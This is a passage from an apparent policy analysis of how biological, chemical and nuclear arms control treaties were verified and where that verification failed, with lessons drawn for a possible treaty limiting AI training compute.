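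The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that he would respond to a germ attack with a nuclear strike. Some advisers feared that American research would help biological weapons spread. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that it was showing poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction without paying for a nuclear programme. Because the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, biological weapons added little to its security, and their spread would threaten it.

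Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the weapons programme just as 25 years of work had finally succeeded. The weapons were worth little to the United States because it had others, including nuclear ones. A country without nuclear weapons could reasonably have valued them much more, which was one reason the United States wanted a ban.

These motives help explain why the BWC has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States had already given up its own weapons, so it gave up nothing more by accepting a weak treaty. American officials also assumed that nuclear weapons would deter the Soviet Union from using any biological weapons it secretly kept. Under the 1972 treaty, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members,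 had a veto.

The United States gave up one means of deterring violations by renouncing first. In the simple model of cheating, much of a cheat's loss comes from the other side ending its restraint, but American restraint did not depend on Soviet compliance. The chance of detection was also low. If a government puts that chance at 5%, the formula p ≥ G / (G + L) implies that it will cheat unless its loss if caught is at least 19 times its gain.

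### What the Soviet Union and Iraq did

Soviet leaders began a large expansion of their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. From the mid-1970s they ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and other medical products. By some estimates, the programme employed as many as 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its peak in the 1980s. Former participants have said that officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, and regarded Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick.

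In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. A Hoover Institution study of biosecurity puts the deaths at 66, and Patrick and Barton at 70. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site. Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American audiences in 1988, and some well-qualified scientists found it plausible.

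The truth came out because the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers then went to the city and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and livestock had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes through the years of secrecy, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

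Western governments learned the size of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin later admitted that the programme had continued throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the Russian military laboratories. According to Patrick and Barton, the US government assesses that Russia and North Korea still have secret offensive programmes.

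Iraq had signed the BWC but not ratified it when it built biological weapons in the 1980s, so it was not yet bound as a full party. Its case is more useful as a test of inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had wider powers there than any arms control treaty has provided, yet for four years Iraq admitted only to defensive research. The inspectors made their breakthrough when they learned from trade records that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not account for the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq admitted putting the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

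Iraq never used its biological weapons in war, so its programme is much better evidence of what the government believed they were worth than of their military value. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research centre, calls biological weapons "easy to create, but hard to use" and says almost no one has used them. He overlooks Japan's attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War, but he is right that use has been rare. The Soviet government nevertheless spent two decades and a great deal of money on them. A government can want a weapon of doubtful military value because it fears a rival has it.

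The BWC may still have done some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the negotiations in Geneva, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. This is plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' drawbacks. Those drawbacks may not last, and a ban that depends on them becomes less secure as the technology improves. Patrick and Barton think that AI combined with new biology could make biological weapons more precise, which would undermine one of Nixon's reasons for giving them up.

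### The attempt to add inspectors

After the revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq, BWC members tried to add verification to the treaty. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible measures, including satellite images, surveys of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring of facilities. The experts found that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that combinations could provide useful evidence. For instance, inspectors might compare a site's declared work with its equipment, its staff's publications and the materials it bought.

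Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared sites, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong and investigated suspected violations.

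The United States rejected the draft that July and said that no redrafting could save it. It gave several reasons:

- The measures would not improve its ability to tell whether a country was complying.
- Visits would put at risk the secrets of its biodefence work and of its biotechnology and drug companies, which were the largest in the world.
- The protocol could weaken the export controls through which a group of supplier countries restricts trade in dangerous biological materials and equipment.

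The same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, which is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who saw a permitted vaccine plant might learn the company's production methods and still not know what the plant had made the week before.

The decision may still have been wrong. European governments thought an imperfect protocol would make cheating riskier and more expensive. British officials ran trial visits in the 1990s and concluded that inspectors could do useful work without taking trade secrets. The US government also had interests it did not stress in public. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects, some of which other countries might have seen as violations. Declarations and visits could have exposed these projects. American drug companies had also lobbied against routine visits.

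Members have not negotiated over a complete verification text since then. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the discussion has largely stagnated and that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

Talks resumed after a review conference in 2022 set up a working group on seven subjects. The group planned 60 days of meetings, 10 of them on one of these subjects, compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The political setting was poor. In the same year, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme and took the complaint to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal, while three members voted against it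 and ten abstained, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Fluegel urged BWC members to treat the speech as a political opening even if AI could not do what Trump had promised.

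The administration has given few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan. When Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, presented the initiative in Geneva in December 2025, he suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

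UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that German researchers are studying how to monitor an industrial process without revealing its confidential details. Their software learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and raises an alarm if the process departs from it, which might mean someone has substituted a harmful strain. The work is at an early stage, and it would help only in plants that inspectors already know about.

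American negotiators have not demanded binding inspections since the speech. In August 2026 they raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification, according to CBW Events. The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. The group's December 2025 session ended without a report, and the annual meeting of members that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

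By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, but each provisional agreement lapses if the whole report fails. On the first day, several delegations had refused in open session to approve wording that they had accepted in private. The unresolved disputes also go well beyond verification. Developing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological materials and equipment to them, and exporting countries insist on making those decisions themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists these transfer controls among the most contested issues.

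The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to agree on recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The draft proposes another working group, open to all members, to develop verification measures and consider whether to make any of them binding, so agreement would not itself produce inspectors. The BWC has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but 54 years after it was signed, it still has no means of verifying that they comply.

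### A verified ban on chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are harder to dismiss as worthless. Armies used them on a huge scale in the First World War, and Iraq used them against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The United States resumed production in 1987, while the Soviet Union held about 40,000 tonnes. Even in 1989, the United States wanted to keep 2% of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined a ban. It gave up that condition in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and its conventional forces had just defeated Iraq. Chemical weapons had therefore lost some but not all of their value to the great powers by the time those countries agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

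The Chemical Weapons Convention has governed the chemical industry since 1997. Members must declare any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The rules depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry uses it. For one group of common industrial chemicals, a plant must report production above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspections above 200 tonnes. The limits are far stricter for chemicals with few uses outside weapons.

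Inspectors from the OPCW, the organisation that administers the treaty, check these declarations. In the years before the Covid pandemic, they visited about 240 industrial sites a year, out of more than 4,000 subject to inspection. At that rate, the average plant would get a visit about once every 17 years, although inspectors visit plants with the more dangerous chemicals much more often.

The OPCW's clearest success is with declared weapons. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and its inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Members were supposed to finish by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension, but the United States did not destroy its last declared weapon until July 2023.

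The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Yet investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine and sarin in further attacks. OPCW experts spent years questioning gaps in Syria's declaration. After the government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been linked to the programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

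Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and within six months a former Russian spy in England was seriously ill from Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Such attacks use amounts far too small to be detected by a system that counts tonnes.

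Under the CWC, any member can demand a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The OPCW's governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one, although the United States has publicly accused several members of violations. A government that did so might reveal what its intelligence agencies knew, and it might face a demand in return. If the inspectors found nothing, it would have embarrassed itself and strengthened the suspect's position.

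### Why chemical inspection was acceptable

Chemical weapons bans are easier to verify than biological ones, partly because of the quantities involved. An army that wants to fight with chemical weapons needs tonnes of them, and has to make, store and load them somewhere. Biological agents reproduce, so a state can keep a very small sample and grow a stock when it wants one. Inspectors can compare what a chemical plant bought, made and sold, and treat a large discrepancy as a sign of a possible violation. The same comparison in a biological laboratory may reveal little, though it worked against Iraq because Iraq's purchases were so large.

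Weapons stocks also gave chemical negotiators a starting point. The United States and the Soviet Union both admitted having chemical weapons, and each wanted to watch the other destroy its stocks. But every member of the BWC says it has no biological weapons, so inspectors would have no declared stocks to check and could only search for undeclared ones.

Industry's attitude also differed between the two treaties. Chemical companies had been embarrassed by sales to Iraq, and they expected a treaty to burden them less if they helped write it. During the 1980s their representatives advised the negotiators, and governments ran trial inspections in working plants. Britain also rehearsed challenge inspections at its own military sites to see whether it could protect its secrets. The CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so companies had a commercial reason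 to want their governments to join. Drug companies had less to gain from a BWC protocol, and a sample of a valuable bacterial strain could reveal years of research.

The negotiators limited what inspectors could learn. Under "managed access", the operator of a sensitive site may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. OPCW inspectors can also run their chemical analyser in a mode that compares a sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. This mode shows only whether there is a match, so the plant's other chemistry stays hidden. Daley's proposal for "filterable" monitoring of AI has a working precedent in these chemical inspections.

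### Which lessons carry over to compute

The CWC shows that states can inspect dual-use factories without judging the purpose of every product. Its reporting and inspection rules apply to a plant once output passes a certain quantity, and a compute threshold would work similarly. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which monitors training runs above one size and forbids them above a larger one, resembles these rules. Quantity rules need regular revision, however. The OPCW's lists left out the Novichok agents until members added them in 2019, after the attack in England. The CWC still covered them because it bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, whether or not they are listed. A compute treaty that set only a numerical limit would have no such general ban to rely on when developers learned to do more with less computation.

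Negotiators can reduce the problem of trade secrets if they start early. Chemical companies accepted inspectors after years of trial inspections showed them what a visit would involve. The biological talks went badly partly because the companies and biodefence agencies with the most to hide were in the country whose support mattered most. The same is true of AI. A compute treaty would need the leading American and Chinese developers to take part in trial inspections before their governments fixed their positions. It would also need a way to deal with intelligence agencies' computers, for which the chemical precedent is less helpful.

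The lower a treaty sets its computing threshold, the smaller the violations inspectors must find. A run on 100,000 AI chips draws about 100 megawatts for the chips alone, so the site is more like a large chemical plant than a biological laboratory. But 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, draw only about as much power as half a dozen electric kettles. A treaty that tries to control clusters that small will face much of the difficulty of biological inspection, while one limited to the largest runs will avoid it, at least until hardware and methods improve.

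Both bans are weak against hidden sites, and the right to demand a challenge inspection has not fixed this. A compute treaty would be safer if some visits to suspected sites were automatic, for example when a site's electricity use or chip purchases don't match its declaration, so that no government has to make an accusation. Inspectors in Iraq got their best lead from records of bacterial nutrient purchases, and chips should be easier to track than nutrients because so few factories make them. Treaty designers should also take insiders seriously as sources, since Western governments learned more about the Soviet programme from defectors than from satellites, and a large secret AI project would need many skilled employees.

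The BWC shows the risk of signing a treaty first and adding inspections later. Once a treaty is in force, members that oppose inspections can block them by withholding agreement, and under a consensus rule a single member can do this. Export controls have caused deadlock in the BWC talks in Geneva and could do the same in talks on compute, since a country that cannot buy advanced chips will probably ask for access to them in return for accepting limits.

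Other parts of the record apply poorly to AI computing power. OPCW inspectors could watch a chemical weapon burn and know that the state no longer had it. Under most compute proposals, the chips stay in use, and inspectors would have to establish every month what they are being used for. The weapons bans also impose little more than paperwork and inconvenience on civilian industry, whereas a ban on large training runs would stop companies from making a product that they and their customers want.

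Physical evidence of a training run may also be harder to find. The pathologists in Sverdlovsk had samples that were still informative 13 years later, and nerve agents leave traces in soil and blood. A training run leaves mainly digital records, which its operator can delete. Under the CWC's challenge procedure, a state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive at its border before letting them into the site. In that time, a developer could stop a run, copy the model elsewhere and wipe the logs.

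The largest difference between the biological weapons treaty and an AI treaty is what happens if a party cheats. The United States was willing to sign the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention without being able to verify it because it expected its nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union from using any biological weapons it hid. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, but the military balance hardly changed. A government that believed a secret AI project could give its rival a decisive lead would have no comparable protection, so it would be unlikely to accept as little verification as the United States did in 1972.

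## The historical record: nuclear weapons

The first detailed plan for international control of nuclear technology failed in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. The agreements that worked came later, once the two were roughly equal and each could destroy the other. The claim that states had weak reasons to want more nuclear weapons holds mainly for states that already had thousands, because a few more added little. A state with none could gain a great deal from its first, and several members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty secretly tried to get one.

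### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could produce material for bombs, and would license and inspect less dangerous work. The American scientists and officials who wrote the original version, including Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national plants, since the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. If only the authority could run such plants, any that inspectors found in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

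Baruch added a rule that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

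The two sides disagreed mainly about who should act first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Historians still argue over whether either government wanted a deal. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and a differently worded treaty probably would not have stopped it.

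The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris, but analysts disagreed at first about whether it came from a weapon, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviets had a bomb. A secret AI training run would not leave even debris as evidence. Panda, who recounts the Soviet case in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), warns that other countries may be slow to learn of a comparable breakthrough in AI.

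If one country had a clear lead in AI and expected it to last, negotiators would face much the same problem as Baruch did. The leader would want working controls before it gave anything up, and the follower would not want to stop while behind.

### Why restraint became possible

By the late 1960s both superpowers could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Extra weapons added little after that. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, published estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number would raise the damage by about one percentage point. In 1972 the two countries agreed to stop adding long-range missile launchers and to limit their defences against missiles, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

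Even then, the ceilings limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile, so their warhead totals rose for years under the agreement. A compute treaty that capped only the number of chips would have the same weakness, because total computing power could keep rising as chips became faster.

A first bomb was worth far more to a country without nuclear weapons than one more bomb was to a superpower. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some countries never wanted a bomb or could not have built one, but others had both the means and a reason to build one. In return for forgoing the bomb, the NPT gave them access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

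Alliances also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea faced nuclear-armed neighbours and had industries capable of supporting a weapons programme, but American forces protected them. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States used South Korea's dependence on that protection to make it cancel the purchase. Such protection depends on the ally keeping its promise. In March 2026 President Macron announced a larger French arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

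It would be hard to make a similar offer to countries without advanced AI. They might accept limits in exchange for access to chips or finished models, but it is less clear who could promise to protect them from a country with a more powerful system. Panda calls finding an equivalent bargain "a tall task". Inspection would also fall on different countries. NPT inspectors work chiefly in states that gave up nuclear weapons, whereas inspectors of large data centres would work mainly in the United States and China, which have the most to hide.

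*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None had a nuclear weapon while still a member. Inspections helped prevent that, but so did technical difficulty, foreign pressure, an Israeli air strike on Syria and a war against Iraq.

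### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Panda and his co-author James McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification. One is safeguards, the IAEA's checks inside states. A state that refuses safeguards is in breach even if it has diverted no material.

A state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and supplies the floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during and after construction. Each facility keeps accounts for every area that material passes through. The central document is an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, location and form (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

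The accounts have to balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and ends with 512 kg. The plant cannot account for 8 kg, which may be a measurement error or material taken to make a bomb.

Inspectors count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They check many containers roughly and a random few precisely, because a state could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. For example, a state that wants 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 200 cans, each holding 2 kg, could empty four cans. Anyone could detect an empty can by lifting it, but inspectors would have to check about 87 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one. The state could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. Inspectors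 would then need to check only about 11 cans for the same chance, but with instruments precise enough to notice that a tenth was missing. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting stored nuclear material. If a seal is intact and the recordings show that no one opened the store, the last count still holds. Some plants must also record each delivery immediately and leave the material in place for a set time, so that inspectors who arrive at random can check it against the record.

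The IAEA tries not to lose track of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for one weapon. Its deadlines for detecting missing material depend on how long a state would need to turn that material into a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is still in spent fuel |
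| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three if it is in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Critics say that a competent designer could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts, and that modern centrifuges enrich uranium too quickly for the deadlines. Accounting alone also cannot detect a small theft at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore relies more heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits at these plants.

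When inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask for an explanation, repeat their measurements or request wider access. If the IAEA still cannot confirm that a state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do. The IAEA's verification budget is small, about $150 million in 2022.

Nuclear material is unusually well suited to inspection and accounting. Making it is the hardest part of building a bomb, and only uranium and plutonium will work. Both emit radiation, and processing them scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth. Taking material from a store to make a bomb also leaves less there than the records show.

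Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. But counting them wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run, since the run doesn't use up any chips. Inspectors would have to account for hours of chip use, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and those hours leave no trace except in records. Computing power also has no natural threshold equivalent to the 8 kg used for plutonium. Panda points out that physics largely determines how much plutonium is dangerous, whereas the danger of an AI system depends on its data, training methods and design as well as its computing power.

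### Secret plants, withdrawal and war

Accounting for declared material has a good record. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead.

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA discovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had followed their rules, which negotiators had designed around declared facilities. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any others, that most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry in secret, and that governments would never let inspectors roam.

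The IAEA first began using powers it already had, such as taking samples from surfaces and asking for building plans earlier. It then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that its board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, and must let inspectors take samples almost anywhere, usually at 24 hours' notice. Each state has to ratify the protocol separately, so adoption has taken years and many states still haven't accepted it. A compute treaty could avoid some of that delay if its first version let inspectors visit undeclared sites and allowed new methods to be adopted by majority vote.

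Even with wider powers, inspectors need to know where to look. The IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share. It is also slow to rule out secret nuclear work. In 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

North Korea shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. When inspectors began work there in 1992, they found that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to explain, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges that its supreme interests are at stake. North Korea kept the plutonium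 and expertise it had gained as a member, which in the simple model of cheating means it kept a large share of the gain after being caught. A state that left a compute treaty would likewise keep its chips, unless the treaty required it to return them.

Iran secretly built enrichment plants at Natanz, which became public in 2002, and Fordow, which Western governments revealed in 2009. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually wide monitoring, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. A UN procurement channel also had to approve many of its nuclear purchases. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 because President Trump considered its terms too weak. Iran then expanded its programme, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By that time, samples from three undeclared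 sites had shown traces of processed uranium that Iran could not convincingly explain.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the time. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. After the attacks, inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. According to Perry World House, attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and to force it to negotiate away its programme had not succeeded as of November 2026.

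Among these cases, better instruments would have helped only in Iraq, where inspectors missed the programme. In North Korea they caught the false declaration within months, and in Iran they verified compliance with a deal that then failed for other reasons.

### Checks between rivals

When rivals verify each other's compliance, they have no neutral agency to decide how much evidence is enough. The 1963 test-ban talks failed partly over this question, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven. The Americans had earlier asked for as many as twenty, and Khrushchev believed they had signalled that they would accept three.

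Four extra inspections would have helped detect a programme of secret nuclear tests, but would have made little difference to the chance of detecting a single one. Suppose Soviet territory produced 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. If one tremor was a nuclear test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven.

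Most weapons programmes need a series of tests. A country that breaks a compute treaty may need only one large training run, though it would probably carry out many smaller experiments first. Random visits to a few sites a year would be a weak safeguard, so inspectors would need either continuous monitoring or good intelligence about where to look.

Scientists kept working on how to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests after diplomats gave up on one. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, met in Geneva to design a worldwide monitoring network. They agreed on how to record and exchange data, then tested the system in three international exercises. In 1988 American and Soviet teams also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Governments already had a tested design for verifying a complete ban when they negotiated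 the 1996 treaty.

That network now has about 300 sensor stations and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Eight had not done so when Baker wrote, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Once the treaty is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each on-site inspection. States can evidently build a monitoring system before they have a binding agreement. Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely.

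The United States and the Soviet Union at first used satellites and other national means to monitor compliance with arms treaties, because the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies and refused to admit them. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and they destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors had to make sure that a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which assembled a permitted long-range missile, was not also shipping a similar-looking banned one.

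About 30 American inspectors lived near the Soviet missile factory and monitored its fence and gates without going inside. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile could leave only through certain exits, where the inspectors measured it, weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed part of it. Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant in Utah. The method worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory on a truck or a train. Guards at the gate of a data centre could check whether chips were leaving, but someone could still send a finished model out over a network cable.

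The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States appears to have detected the tests by its own means. Here too, verification was adequate but did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The two later treaties on long-range weapons, START I and New START, allowed 28 and 18 inspections a year. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile while a soft cover hid their design. The negotiators dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates, which had proved expensive and not very useful. They kept an exchange of missile-test data because some senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator considered it unnecessary.

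Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it mainly to that war and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then.

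China's rise also makes it harder to use the old formula of equal numbers, which can work between two countries. An American arsenal equal to Russia's looks inadequate to officials who fear fighting Russia and China together, but one large enough to match both looks threatening to each. AI may be simpler in this respect as long as the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

The wider bargain behind the NPT is also under strain. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document. The treaty remains in force and inspections continue, but many members without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. A compute treaty that let the leading countries keep their advantage in return for a vague promise could cause the same resentment.

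### What carries over to AI

Baker's study is the most detailed case for learning from this history. It considers rules on training runs that use very large numbers of chips, with devices built into the chips to record their use. For each likely objection, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame an objection at least as serious. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Companies might fear that inspections would expose their secrets, but states let inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges. Rough estimates suggest that inspecting the chips would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

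The optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they are computing, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can expand. Nuclear verification grew in that way, from research reactors to whole civilian industries and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones.

Baker's study is a good answer to the claim that verification would be unprecedented, but overcoming each objection in a different treaty doesn't show that one treaty could overcome them all. Baker also sets aside other reasons why negotiations might fail, including lack of political will.

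The record of success also rests on few cases. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but Baker finds at most a few known attempts at serious violations under them. Even if inspectors had caught three out of three, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, because a system with that rate would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, acknowledges that the record would omit any undiscovered violations and that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what a computer was doing.

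In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), Panda and Christopher LaRoche object to the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that nuclear history has nothing like the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Private firms also develop most advanced AI, whereas states have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, participants doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system, and favoured smaller agreements and regular contact between experts.

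These criticisms apply more to a treaty's purpose than to its inspections. A limit on training applies before a company has anything to release, and the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations. The criticism about public release matters most if the limit fails. A stolen or published model can spread to thousands of users within days, and no inspector could recover the copies, whereas stolen plutonium cannot be copied. A compute treaty would therefore need to detect violations sooner than nuclear safeguards do, and a one-month deadline could be too long.

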